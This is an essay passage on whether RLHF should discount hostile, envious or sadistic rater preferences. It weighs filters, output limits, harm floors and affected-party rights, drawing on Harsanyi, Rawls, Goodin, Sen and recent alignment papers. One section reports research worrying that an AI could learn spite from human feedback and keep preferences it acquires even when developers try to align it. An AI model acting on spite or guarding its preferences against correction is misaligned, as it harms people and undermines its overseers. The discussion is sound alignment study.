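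Envy has roughly the same mathematical effect as sadism. Suppose Alice is better off than Bob, and the gap between them makes him unhappy at a rate e. His utility is then

u_B = w_B − e · (w_A − w_B) = (1 + e) · w_B − e · w_A

so his caring factor toward Alice is −e. But his envy has also raised the weight on his own well-being to 1 + e. If a designer set only the negative factor to zero, an envious Bob with e = 0.5 would have his well-being counted one and a half times. She would have to remove the whole comparison with Alice to avoid rewarding him for his envy.

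To remove a rater's envy, the designer has to know how envious the rater is. Russell points out that a person may both care a great deal about someone and envy him. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 toward Bob and envies him at a rate of 0.3. Her utility is 1.3 · w_A + 0.2 · w_B. A different Alice, with no envy and a caring factor of about 0.15, would make exactly the same choices. Yet removing envy should leave the first Alice with a caring factor of 0.5 and the second with about 0.15. In this simple model, the designer could not tell which Alice she was dealing with, however many choices between outcomes for Alice and Bob she observed.

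Russell is also reluctant to discard envy and pride because they are so common. Many things people want are positional goods, such as an Olympic medal, whose value depends partly on other people not having one. People also draw self-esteem from the standing of their nation, family or football team. He suspects that the positive forms of pride may be essential to self-respect. A user who wants an assistant to make his job application the best in the pile wants the others to rank below it, but it would be strange to call him hostile to the other applicants.

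In the book, Russell therefore only considers giving pride and envy little or no weight, and then lists these difficulties. In his slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, however, he proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy together. Russell's caution in the book seems right, because a developer can justify discarding a rating given out of sadism without first deciding how to treat the preferences of people who like to win.

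Another obstacle to using Russell's proposal with ordinary RLHF is that RLHF does not separate learning preferences from acting on them. Russell's robot would learn what people want, including nasty wishes, but would not have to act on all of it, so he thinks a machine could study the preferences of sadistic demons without behaving like one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that standard RLHF compresses human preferences into a single reward signal. Developers cannot subtract the malice from a reply's score afterward, so they would have to filter the ratings before training the reward model.

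### Keeping an AI from learning spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose such a filter for a different reason. They work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on a very large scale, and they worry that the AI itself could become hostile. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes a general wish to harm others, hostility toward a particular group, and a desire for vengeance on anyone who has done wrong.

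Their main concern is conflict between powerful AI systems. Fighting usually harms both sides, which gives them a reason to settle. A spiteful system benefits from the other side's losses, so it has less reason to settle and might destroy a great deal that both sides could have shared. It might also cause suffering for its own sake.

Macé and colleagues think an AI could learn spite from people. If a human demonstrator often retaliates when he gains nothing by it, an AI trained to imitate him might come to value retaliation for its own sake. They suggest filtering out human feedback that could select for spite and telling human overseers what kinds of demonstrations to give. They focus on preferences because an agent will generally try to preserve the ones it has, so a modest influence during training might last even if the developers fail to align the AI in other ways.

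They are not confident that this would work, and they think it could backfire, since rivals might offer worse deals to an AI that seemed less willing to fight. They expect this effect to be small, and consider reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

Macé and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on what anyone owes to hostile raters, or on how to add up utilities, so a developer could accept it without being a utilitarian. It also covers more cases than Harsanyi's. Suppose raters prefer a story in which the author gloats over the torture of an invented villain. Nobody has been harmed, so Harsanyi's argument gives no reason to exclude the ratings, but Macé and colleagues would have some reason to worry about what a model learns from them. However, a filter that removed all cruelty from fiction would have serious drawbacks, and they give no evidence that ratings of stories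 make an AI spiteful.

### Deserved punishment and moral disapproval

Macé and colleagues count vengeance as spite, which includes the wish to see wrongdoers suffer because they have done wrong. *Antisocial Preferences*, a short essay in the online science magazine Edge, instead distinguishes spite, envy and malice from altruistic punishment, in which someone punishes another person for violating a social norm, and treats such punishment as prosocial. This choice greatly affects how many preferences would be left out. According to Macé and colleagues, few people have a general, unconditional wish to seriously harm others, but the preference for punishing wrongdoing is everywhere.

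Suppose a user asks whether a man who defrauded pensioners should get early release from prison. Reply A argues for release, and reply B for the full sentence. One rater picks B because early release might encourage other fraudsters. Macé and colleagues would not call her spiteful, since she sees the punishment only as a means of deterrence. Another rater picks B because she thinks the man deserves it. She is spiteful by their definition, and so is a neighbor of the man who simply likes the thought of him in prison.

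These last two preferences probably don't have equally little claim to be counted. The rater who cares about desert accepts limits that the neighbor does not. She would change her mind if the man turned out to be innocent, object to adding twenty years to his sentence, and apply the same standard to her own brother. Harsanyi himself followed Kant in treating this kind of consistency as a mark of moral judgment. It separates most people who believe in punishment from most people who enjoy it, though it can't settle every case, because a fanatic might sincerely accept the same fate for himself.

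A rater's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a rater who says she chose the harsh reply to discourage fraud may be wrong about her motive. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and others suggesting that people do not consciously consider deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and may take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

Resentment is the oddest item on Harsanyi's list. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he says that people have good reasons to resent a bad teacher. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished resentment from envy and classed resentment as a moral feeling, a response to a wrong. A tenant whose landlord evicted her illegally may well resent him and may want an assistant to describe what he did harshly. If her resentment disqualified her preference, the people with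 the best reason to complain would have their preferences excluded. It makes more sense to exclude resentment only when it isn't a response to a wrong that the other person did.

Sincere disapproval creates the opposite problem. Suppose most raters want an assistant to refuse to help two men plan their wedding, because they believe that the marriage is wrong and that the men would be better off without it. These raters do not want the couple to fare worse, so their preference is not hostile. The filter therefore keeps it, and the couple get no help. Harsanyi's rule does not give the couple the protection they would have under Dworkin's right of moral independence.

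For the same reason, a filter for ill will might well miss Dworkin's Nazi, who holds a theory about who is entitled to what and could hold it without any pleasure in other people's suffering. A developer could stretch the word "hostile" to cover any belief that some people matter less, but that would exclude moral opinions for their content, which needs a different justification from Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's qualifier "clearly" is worth keeping. Sadism and open malice are clearly hostile, but belief in punishment and disapproval of a way of life usually aren't, so people who need protection from those preferences need another kind of rule.

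### Would better information remove hostility?

Harsanyi had to do more than replace manifest preferences with true ones, because well-informed people can still be hostile. Some hostility does depend on mistakes, however. Harsanyi's 1992 paper describes someone who dislikes a new acquaintance because the man's accent or appearance reminds him of a bad teacher from many years before. The person may never realize where the dislike came from, but if he did, it would presumably fade.

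The philosopher Richard Brandt, in an essay for *Preferences* (1998), a collection edited by Fehige and Wessels, gave a longer list of defects that reflection can correct. A preference may come from a false or unjustified belief, a passing mood, a teacher's suggestion, or an unusual experience that the person has generalized too far. The person may also have overlooked an unpleasant fact about what he wants, pictured the facts poorly, or failed to notice a difference between two things. Hostility can come from nearly all of these. A rater who wants a humiliating letter for the tenant may have assumed that the tenant is lying about having lost his job, or may never have pictured him opening the letter in front of his children.

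Another case is passing anger, as in Russell's example of a mother who slaps a stubborn ten-year-old and regrets it at once. He says a robot should usually attribute the slap to anger and lack of self-control, not to a considered wish to hurt the child. Harsanyi would agree, since he takes a person's true preferences to be those they have in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

Developers can therefore reduce some hostility without excluding anyone, by giving raters more background about the people in a conversation and more time to decide. This is worth trying before any filter, because it does not require developers to judge whose preferences are legitimate.

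But more information doesn't always make people kinder. Someone who is on good terms with his neighbor may learn that she once informed on him to the police, and hate her from then on. The farmer in Sachs's story was right about the flood and about what his neighbor had lost. In the 1992 paper, Harsanyi says that people use reason to discover what the world is like and which features of it might be worth wanting, but that once the facts are given, psychological drives determine the direction of their desires. So someone can have accurate beliefs and still want to see others humbled.

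Harsanyi had some grounds for optimism, because he thought that people everywhere share much the same basic desires. His list includes health, security, love, friendship, knowledge and a wish to act in line with one's own moral values, but not cruelty. He added, though, that people rank these desires very differently, even when they are well informed. Most people's hostility might shrink on reflection, but the definition of an informed preference doesn't guarantee that it would disappear.

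*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), by the philosopher Sharon Street, discusses Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has made no factual or logical mistake, and his values are fully consistent. Street believes that a person's reasons depend on that person's own values, so she accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people. She also thinks he would be so unlike any real human being that ordinary intuitions about him are a poor guide. But if he is even possible, then someone can be informed, consistent and malicious. A society that counts informed preferences would therefore need a separate rule to leave his out.

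Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a more ambitious correction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act only where those wishes agreed. The proposal has no separate step for removing malice, so it relies on the idealization and the need for agreement to remove it.

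Idealizing people's preferences and requiring agreement among them would remove some of the hostility. A man who is ashamed of his envy wishes he were more generous, and his idealized self would be. Street's Caligula has no such wish, so becoming more like the person he wants to be might make him worse. The agreement requirement would still exclude his preferences, because almost nobody else shares them. Two groups that hated each other would also fail to agree on any harm. Yudkowsky thought that stopping the AI from doing something should take less agreement than making it act, which would help a threatened minority.

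Requiring agreement gives much less protection against a hatred that most of humanity shares. If nearly everyone still despised some small group after ideal reflection, that group's own objections might be the only thing preventing the hatred from counting, and whether they were enough would depend on where Yudkowsky set the threshold for agreement. Harsanyi's rule would exclude the majority's malice however many people shared it and however carefully they had thought it through.

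## The view that every rating should count and the results should be limited instead

Filtering out ratings motivated by ill will requires someone to decide which ratings those are. Another approach counts every rating, including hostile ones, and sets limits on what the assistant may do that apply regardless of the combined ratings. Its defenders need to explain why hostile preferences should count at all, and why some results are wrong no matter how many people favor them.

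### Why count a sadist's preference?

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams, J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant is a deluded sadist who enjoys the torments of people who don't exist. He compared it with an empty universe, and with one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over the imagined victims. The philosopher G. E. Moore had held that enjoying another's pain is bad in itself, so he would have preferred either alternative, but Smart preferred the sadist's universe. He thought people find this repugnant because real sadists do harm, which has taught people to loathe the state of mind as well as its effects.

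The example supports less than it seems to. The sadist is harmless because nobody acts on what he wants, whereas developers collect ratings in order to act on them. At most, Smart shows that a hostile rater's satisfaction is worth something when it harms nobody. The political philosopher Robert Goodin thought even this conclusion was awkward for utilitarians. In *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, he complains that someone who looks only at utility cannot distinguish between a starving man's benefit from being fed and his benefit from having his sadism indulged. Smart would presumably accept this and say the difference lies in how much each benefit harms other people.

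R. M. Hare, a moral philosopher at Oxford, reached a similar position from the logic of moral language. He argued that anyone who says he ought to do something to another person must accept that others ought to do it to him if he were in that person's place. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he imagined a Nazi who discovers that he is of Jewish descent. Hare thought most Nazis would then give up the principle that Jews should die. He accepted that a rare fanatic would say that he too should die, and he had no argument that would change that person's mind.

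Hare gave a better answer in *Moral Thinking* (1981), where he claimed that a person who fully imagines being in the victim's place acquires a preference about what happens to him there, as strong as the victim's own. The fanatic must weigh the preferences he acquires this way against his ideal, and give up the ideal unless it is stronger than all of them combined. Hare accepted that a fanatic with preferences that strong ought to prevail, but he didn't expect anyone to meet one. For much of the book he set external preferences aside to simplify the argument, but he didn't claim to have shown that they deserve no weight.

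Hare's answer deals with one person who has a monstrous passion. The five raters hostile to W each care only slightly, but together they outvote her well-wishers when she is not in the pool.

Hare thought, however, that people should usually follow firm, simple principles, such as a ban on cruelty, rather than add up preferences in each case. The right principles, in his view, were those an impartial and fully informed thinker would choose after counting everyone's preferences. A developer could similarly count every preference when choosing the limits, then not let later ratings override them. But the limits would depend on the facts. Hare remarked that the Romans could have had chariot races instead of killings in the arena and been just as excited. If a population had no such substitute for acting on its hatred, counting every preference might lead to a rule that permitted it.

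### Equal standing and the inspection of motives

Another argument for counting every rating is based on fairness rather than utility. Election officials don't ask voters why they chose a candidate, and they count a spiteful ballot like any other. A developer who discards ratings because of their motives treats some adults' judgments as symptoms rather than opinions. The excluded raters have no good way to defend themselves, since they can't prove what their motives were. Developers will also misjudge some motives, and those mistakes may especially affect people who express themselves bluntly or have good reason to be angry.

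But W has standing too. Goodin distinguishes input filters, which remove some preferences before a decision is made, from output filters, such as rights, which block certain decisions afterward. In the version of his essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), he argues that output filters alone are not enough, because people's dignity suffers when society officially recognizes other people's mean motives, even if those motives don't affect the outcome. On this view, limiting the results may protect W from a bad outcome, but it still harms her dignity because contempt for her was counted as a consideration.

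Goodin proposes a mild remedy. The British House of Commons and the US Congress already restrict insults in debate, and he would extend that protection to ordinary citizens and groups. Legislators could still vote as their racist constituents wished, but they couldn't give racist reasons in the chamber. He concedes that this is little more than a "polite fiction", but argues that symbols and gestures matter more than anything else in conferring dignity.

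RLHF more or less satisfies that rule already, because comparisons usually come without reasons and nobody officially recognizes the contempt behind them. W will probably never learn the result of the count. Goodin's argument from dignity would have more force if a developer published raters' comments, or announced that it had weighed their contempt for her and found it insufficient. For ordinary ratings, the better reason for an input filter is that hostile preferences may still influence everything the limits allow.

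Goodin also thought that people partly launder their own preferences. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters gain little by voting selfishly and often use their votes to take a moral stand. He cites reports that Thai villagers voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because the community's interests became more important to them during the discussion. A contractor who supplies a few hundred ratings among many thousands may be in a similar position. However, people who lose nothing by taking a moral stand can take a harsh one. Goodin notes that voters may behave more fanatically in politics than in their own lives, and he expects "principled malevolence" to survive self-laundering.

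### Limits that come before the count

John Rawls offers a reason for limiting results that doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. In his method, as Neuman (2026) summarizes it in *Justice After Identity*, people choose the principles for society's basic institutions without knowing their own class, race, talents, religion or idea of a good life. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties, and that gains to some people could not then make up for severe losses to others.

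In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls considers someone who enjoys seeing other people with less liberty than he has. Rawls says this person has no claim to his enjoyment, because he could have it only by violating a principle that he would himself have accepted. His desire gets no weight, however strong it is and however many people share it. The same applies to desires without malice, so a factory owner who wanted his workers to have fewer liberties because it would save him money would have no claim either.

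Rawls's approach differs from Harsanyi's exclusion of hostile preferences, although the results overlap. Harsanyi starts with the attitude behind a preference, while Rawls considers first what satisfying it would require. Dworkin's rights also limit results, but he justified them on the grounds that external preferences could distort the count.

Ignorance of one's identity doesn't produce such limits by itself. Neuman points out that Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment, in which the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, and showed that a chooser who maximizes expected utility would become a utilitarian. Rawls needs his choosers to be unwilling to gamble with their basic liberties. That seems reasonable when they risk slavery or persecution, but less obviously so when they risk a rude reply, since a demeaning reply about W leaves her liberties intact. An AI developer can therefore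 follow Rawls in setting limits first and letting preferences decide only what the limits leave open, but needs another basis for the limits.

### A floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose such limits in *Position*. They reject aggregated preferences as a target for AI, but their limits could be added to a system that counts every rating. They would train an assistant for competence, judged by whether its advice works, not by whether people like it. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness restrict how it may pursue that goal. For example, it can write a persuasive sales pitch but can't invent a customer's testimonial, however much the user would gain from it. If no useful reply stays within the restrictions, the assistant declines.

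Above this floor, Kazeev and Phan want assistants to adapt to local preferences about language, manners, and questions of values on which people really disagree, such as how much adult children owe their parents. They would allow an assistant to adapt on a question of values if no external benchmark shows one side to be right and neither side violates the floor.

They want a floor because many common preferences are harsh toward other people. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. They also estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. An assistant that faithfully reflected those majorities' views would treat a great many people badly.

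The floor gives W little protection, however. The demeaning reply contains the same information as the respectful one, so it is just as accurate. It need not be dishonest, and insulting someone is often legal. A false accusation against her or a forged document would breach the floor, but contempt alone would not.

Kazeev and Phan say their commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence, but it is hard to see how the floor alone does this. In the case of physical punishment of children, accuracy and competence help, because evidence that it harms children's development counts against recommending it. Lawfulness doesn't help, because by their own figures such punishment remains legal at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. They also say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark, so an assistant that told a woman her place was in the home might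 pass both of their tests for a legitimate disagreement, which is surely not what they want. They mention separate safety boundaries against replies that are lawful but harmful. W needs these boundaries, but Kazeev and Phan don't explain how to draw them.

### Maximizing welfare with a floor under each rater

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, published a more mathematical version, which keeps the full count of preferences and adds limits to it. Their method first estimates how much each rater values each feature of an output. It then describes an AI by how far its choices lean toward each feature, on average, compared with tossing a coin between the two options. Multiplying the two sets of numbers feature by feature and adding up the results gives rater n's welfare, U_n. A rater with a welfare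 of zero does as well as he would from coin tosses, and one with negative welfare does worse. The developer then solves this problem:

maximize Σ w_n · U_n  subject to U_n ≥ b_n for every rater n

Here w_n is the weight the developer gives to rater n, and b_n is the floor for that rater's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that solving this problem is the same as maximizing an ordinary weighted sum in which a rater gets extra weight only if he would otherwise fall below his floor. The developer might set every floor at zero, or let each rater lose no more than, say, 5 percent of the most he could have gained.

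They tried this on the Community Alignment dataset, using the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Without floors, some raters ended up worse off than under coin tosses, both when the system maximized total welfare and when it copied standard RLHF. Floors kept everyone at or above the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of that drop came from a small number of raters whose floors were hard to meet.

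Wojtowicz and colleagues also used data on kidney allocation and on trolley problems, in which a vehicle must hit one group or another. Their main figures for these datasets are for a different rule, which answers each question as a randomly chosen rater would. That rule lost 15.7 percent of the highest possible total welfare on the kidney data and 41.8 percent on the trolley data. The kidney raters mostly agreed about which features counted in a patient's favor but differed over how much, whereas the trolley raters often wanted opposite things. The figures measure how much welfare is lost by following one random rater when raters disagree, and they don't measure the effect of harm floors.

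A harm floor for the trolley raters would also rest on weak estimates. In a revised version of the paper, the fitted preferences predicted about 88 percent of the kidney choices held back for testing, but only 60 percent of the trolley choices, where guessing would get 50. If the estimates are that poor, keeping every rater's estimated welfare above zero doesn't guarantee much about what the raters wanted.

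### Whose harm does the floor limit?

In this scheme, the raters have floors. In the kidney data, each respondent chose between two patients described by their elderly dependents, the years of life they would gain, obesity, weekly working hours and time on the waiting list. The trolley data includes characters such as a homeless person and a criminal. None of these patients or characters has a floor or a term in the sum. If a respondent dislikes fat people and would rather a thin patient got the kidney, the method counts that outcome as a gain in his welfare and the opposite outcome as a harm to him. If he is outvoted often enough, his floor gives his preference extra weight.

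The formula gives odd results when applied to the ten raters and W. For simplicity, suppose the assistant only ever chooses between the respectful and the demeaning reply. The table shows how often it gives the respectful reply if the developer maximizes total welfare under different floors.

| Floors | W is a rater | W is not a rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Every rater does at least as well as from a coin toss | 50% | 50% |
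| Only W has a floor, at the coin-toss level | 100% | 50% |
| Only W has a floor, at half her greatest possible gain | 100% | 75% |

Giving every rater a floor of zero means counting a hostile rater's disappointment as the same kind of harm as W's humiliation, and it makes W worse off if she is in the pool. The assistant would always respect her if there were no floors, but with them it has to demean her half the time, because each hostile rater would otherwise do worse than he would from a coin toss.

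In practice, a floor applies to a rater's average over all requests. A hostile rater who gets good answers about compound interest may therefore stay above zero even if the assistant never demeans anyone, and his floor would then make no difference. But the assistant could also demean W once and offset it in her average by giving her good recipes.

The August paper also proposes a limit on the loss that accommodating one rater imposes on all the others, and presents this as a way to reduce the influence of whoever is causing harm. In this example, however, the other raters' preferences favor the demeaning reply by 5 to 3 once W is left out, so respecting her imposes a loss on them. If the developer allows no such loss, measured against a coin toss, the assistant may respect her no more than half the time. The rule therefore reduces W's influence, because she objects so strongly to being demeaned.

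Wojtowicz and colleagues make no mathematical error here, but they assume that a rater's preferences measure his own welfare. That is reasonable when people rate answers to their own questions. When people rate how an assistant treats strangers, the assumption counts an external preference as a personal one. The last two rows of the table show that a floor can work if it protects W's own stake, whether or not she is a rater. They also show that a low floor isn't enough, because if she is not a rater, the raters' preferences lead the assistant to treat her only as well as the floor requires.

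### Where a limit protects W and where it doesn't

A direct rule about outputs is simpler. A rule that the assistant must not demean people, reveal a private address, or make up accusations protects W regardless of who the raters are. The developer doesn't have to estimate her welfare or work out anyone's motives. The rule also limits the effect of preferences that a filter for ill will would keep. Landlords who merely want their rent can't get threatening letters if the assistant may not threaten tenants. Raters who disapprove of two men marrying can't make the assistant turn the couple away if it must give all couples the same help with a lawful wedding. A rule against discrimination can also exclude biased replies when the raters didn't notice the bias.

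But suppose there is a third, cold reply, C. It gives the same information about W without insulting her, but leaves out the small courtesies that the respectful reply includes and the assistant usually offers. The rule bars only the demeaning reply. The five hostile raters can no longer have their first choice, so they pick the cold reply over the respectful one. W and her three well-wishers prefer the respectful one.

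The cold reply wins 5 to 4, or 5 to 3 if W is not a rater. Under the same training assumptions as before, the assistant is cold to W about 90 percent of the time if she is a rater, and more than 99 percent if she isn't. Counting strength of preference may not help her either. Her preference for the respectful reply counted for 4 units when the alternative was demeaning, but if it counts for only 1 unit when the alternative is cold, the respectful reply has 4 units in total against 5. An input filter that removed the hostile ratings would get her the respectful reply in all these cases.

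A developer could add more rules, but a rule against coldness is hard to write. Coldness is harder to recognize than an insult, because a brief, neutral answer is often what a user wants. A more promising rule would require the assistant to treat W as it would treat anyone else in her situation. Testers could check this by changing the name or group mentioned in a request and comparing the replies. That rule would also apply to the assistant that plays down a popular singer's tax fraud but not an accountant's. It would not stop an assistant from being equally cold to everybody.

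### Do limits bring the filter back?

A critic can say that limiting results amounts to filtering ratings. When a developer bars the demeaning reply, every rating in its favor loses its effect, as if it had been discarded. The limit even overrides more ratings than a filter for malice would, because it also overrides those from raters who chose that reply for being shorter. And whoever wrote the rule had already decided that nobody is entitled to have W demeaned.

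Much of this is true. A limit expresses a moral judgment, and its defenders should admit that. But the judgment is about replies, which anyone can read, rather than raters' motives. It applies equally to kind and malicious raters, so it doesn't single anybody out as unfit to be heard. Raters can also argue against a published rule, whereas someone a developer has excluded for malice can only insist that he meant well. Limits therefore answer the complaint about inspecting motives, even though they aren't neutral.

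Kazeev and Phan go further and defend their floor as more than one culture's taste. They admit that the choice of floor comes from a tradition, but argue that each part of it is judged by something other than popularity. Accuracy is judged by the facts, honesty by what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They add that people need these things to achieve almost any goal. This is a fairly good defense of accuracy, but the limits that are easiest to defend as neutral help W least. A rule against contempt is much harder to defend this way, because no measurement shows how much respect she is owed.

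In the revised version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing floors and weights concentrates power in whoever chooses them, but reply that standard RLHF already distributes harm among people through the choice of who enters the pool, and that their method at least makes the consequences visible. Who should write the limits is a separate question, but letting the raters vote on them wouldn't remove the difficulty, because five people who want W demeaned could also vote against a rule that forbids it.

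Goodin saw the same problem in constitutions, which majorities can amend. He found it encouraging that people who think little of various constitutional rights so seldom seriously try to repeal them. He explained this partly by arguing that people accept limits on their own preferences in return for limits on everyone else's. That bargain gives a majority no reason to protect a minority whose restraint it will never need. Goodin thought only moral principle could explain why majorities tolerate the rules in those cases. Most people in W's position are not raters, so they have nothing to offer raters in exchange for accepting limits.

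## The view that the people affected should decide

On this view, the people an output affects should decide how an assistant treats them. In the ten-rater example, the choice between the two replies would belong to W, so she would not need to bargain with the raters. She would pick the respectful reply, however many people dislike her. Nobody would have to inspect the other raters' motives or draw up a list of forbidden replies.

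Letting W decide goes further than counting her welfare. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. A socially aligned assistant would weigh W's humiliation against what other people want, and if enough of them were hostile, their wishes might outweigh it. If W decides, the assistant doesn't weigh her humiliation against their wishes.

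### Lewd, Prude and one copy of a book

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that society should leave some choices to the individual, such as whether to sleep on his back or his belly, even if most of the community has a view. He then proved that even a very small amount of this kind of liberty can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences.

Sen proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a social choice can meet three conditions at once. The rule must work for any rankings people might have (unrestricted domain). If everyone prefers x to y, society must not choose y when x is available (the weak Pareto principle, or unanimity). At least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of options (minimal liberalism). The options in such a pair are meant to differ only in something private to that person. Suzumura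 (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, defines this kind of right precisely: if the pair (x, y) is in person i's protected sphere and i prefers x to y, then society never chooses y from a set that contains x.

His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would like to read it, but he would get more enjoyment from the thought of it shocking Prude. Prude does not want to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, separates what each man wants for himself from what he wants for the other. Made-up numbers show how the two parts combine.

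| Who reads | Lewd about himself | Lewd about Prude | Lewd's total | Prude about himself | Prude about Lewd | Prude's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Prude | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lewd has the final say between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He prefers to read it, which rules out nobody reading it. Prude has the same say over his own reading, and he prefers that nobody read it, which rules out Prude reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so unanimity rules out Lewd reading it, and no option remains.

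The conflict comes from the columns about the other man. If both columns were zero, Lewd would rather read the book than have Prude read it. The two men would no longer share a preference that conflicts with their rights, and society could let Lewd read and leave Prude alone. It would also be enough for only one of them to care less. For example, if Lewd valued Prude's shock at 0.5 instead of 2, he would prefer to read the book himself, and the two men would no longer agree. Harsanyi's filter would also resolve this case, because Lewd's pleasure in Prude's discomfort is hostile, whether or not Prude's worries about Lewd are.

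Dworkin's filter also gives the book to Lewd, against both men's wishes. Chang reports a general version of this complaint from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who claim that any measure of social welfare that depends on anything besides each person's overall utility will sometimes favor a policy that leaves everyone worse off. A developer who leaves out preferences about other people therefore has to explain why overriding everyone's wishes can be acceptable, or find a way to avoid it.

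### Giving up a right or giving up unanimity

In 1974 Allan Gibbard proposed keeping unanimity and letting people waive their rights. A person would waive a right when insisting on it would let other people's rights and unanimous preferences lead to an outcome he likes no better than the one he was trying to avoid. Prude could insist that nobody read the book, but Lewd would then exercise his own right to read it. Prude thinks that is worse than reading it himself, so he waives his right and reads the book. Lewd has no reason to waive his right, because nobody reading the book is his worst outcome.

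Chang also favors rights that people can waive, and argues that fairness should matter only when it protects someone who is willing to invoke it. Peter Hammond's *Rights, Free Exchange, and Widespread Externalities* (1998) traces the paradox to people's rights to do things that affect others badly, and suggests that a finite group can trade such rights by bargaining. The result is still odd, because the man who wanted to be left alone ends up reading a book he hates to keep his neighbor Lewd from reading it. Whether the bargain is fair depends largely on whether he ever had a legitimate say in what Lewd reads.

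In 1975 Julian Blau looked instead at the preferences behind the agreement. He called some of them meddlesome, roughly meaning that a person cares more about overruling someone else in that person's own affairs than about getting his way in his own. Rankings alone can be enough to identify such a preference. Lewd ranks Prude reading the book first, reading it himself second, and nobody reading it last, so he cares more about whether Prude reads it than about whether he does. Prude is meddlesome in the same way. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) connects Blau's idea with one defense of overruling unanimity, which is that the motives behind an agreement may disregard other people's rights. If society discounts the meddlesome preferences, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not.

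Sen's own remedy, from 1976, relies on self-restraint. As Suzumura reconstructs it, a liberal person wants society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with what other people want within their own protected spheres. Suppose Prude is liberal in this sense. Together, the two men's rights rank Lewd reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above Prude reading. Prude shares only the second of these preferences, so he asks society to count only that one. Suzumura proves that one liberal person is enough to avoid the paradox, as long as people's rights do not already conflict.

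For W, discounting is much more useful than waiving. She could let an assistant tell an embarrassing story about her in return for something she wants, but she will never meet the raters or learn what the assistant says. A developer who assumed she had waived her right would be taking the decision away from her. Sen's remedy instead depends on raters volunteering, and the five hostile raters are unlikely to ask a developer to ignore their opinion of W.

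Giving rights to groups instead of individuals does not remove the conflict. Dietrich and List prove that it can arise between two groups with no members in common, even if each group has the final say only when all its members agree. This happens when the questions are connected, which roughly means that once some other answers are fixed, the answer to one question can restrict the answer to another. Rights cause no conflict if people live on separate islands and nothing on one island affects the others, but Dietrich and List think such cases are rare. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has shown that the conflict can also persist when people are allowed to describe the same event differently, with one calling a reply a joke and another an insult.

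### Does the theorem show that RLHF is impossible?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem and Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting rules to RLHF. The raters are the voters and the AI's outputs are the options. A rater's protected sphere might include her idea of harmlessness, such as avoiding a stereotype about her race or gender. Mishra concludes that no democratic version of RLHF can protect more than one rater's private ethical preferences regardless of what the others want, and that universal alignment by this method is impossible. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users.

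The paper's example does not produce the paradox, though this mistake does not affect the theorem. Two raters consider three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Respecting individual preferences is supposed to put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. The raters agree only that 3 ranks above 1, so society can rank the statements 2, 3, 1 without violating anyone's rights or the unanimous preference.

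A different example does show a conflict between individual rights and unanimous preferences. An assistant writing a speech for an office party can joke about W, joke about her colleague V, or leave out the jokes. W would rather be teased than have no jokes, but she would most enjoy seeing V squirm. V hates being teased and would most like no jokes, but she would rather be teased than watch W get all the attention. Each woman has the final say between jokes about herself and no jokes. W's right rules out a speech without jokes, and V's rules out jokes about V. Since both prefer jokes about V to jokes about W, unanimity rules out jokes about W, which leaves no acceptable option.

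Ordinary RLHF avoids this problem because it gives no rater the final say over anything. A reward model's scores always produce a consistent order. The drawback is that W's view of a reply about herself is only one rating among many, if it is included at all. Sen's theorem is therefore mainly a warning about adding individual rights to RLHF.

Even then, a developer may rarely run into the problem. The theorem shows that some set of rankings defeats every rule, but not how common such rankings are. The contradiction also requires everyone to prefer a swap, such as replacing jokes about W with jokes about V. Raters who compare two replies about W never express such a preference. A developer could give W the final say over those two replies and V the final say over a similar pair about her, and no unanimous rating would conflict with either decision.

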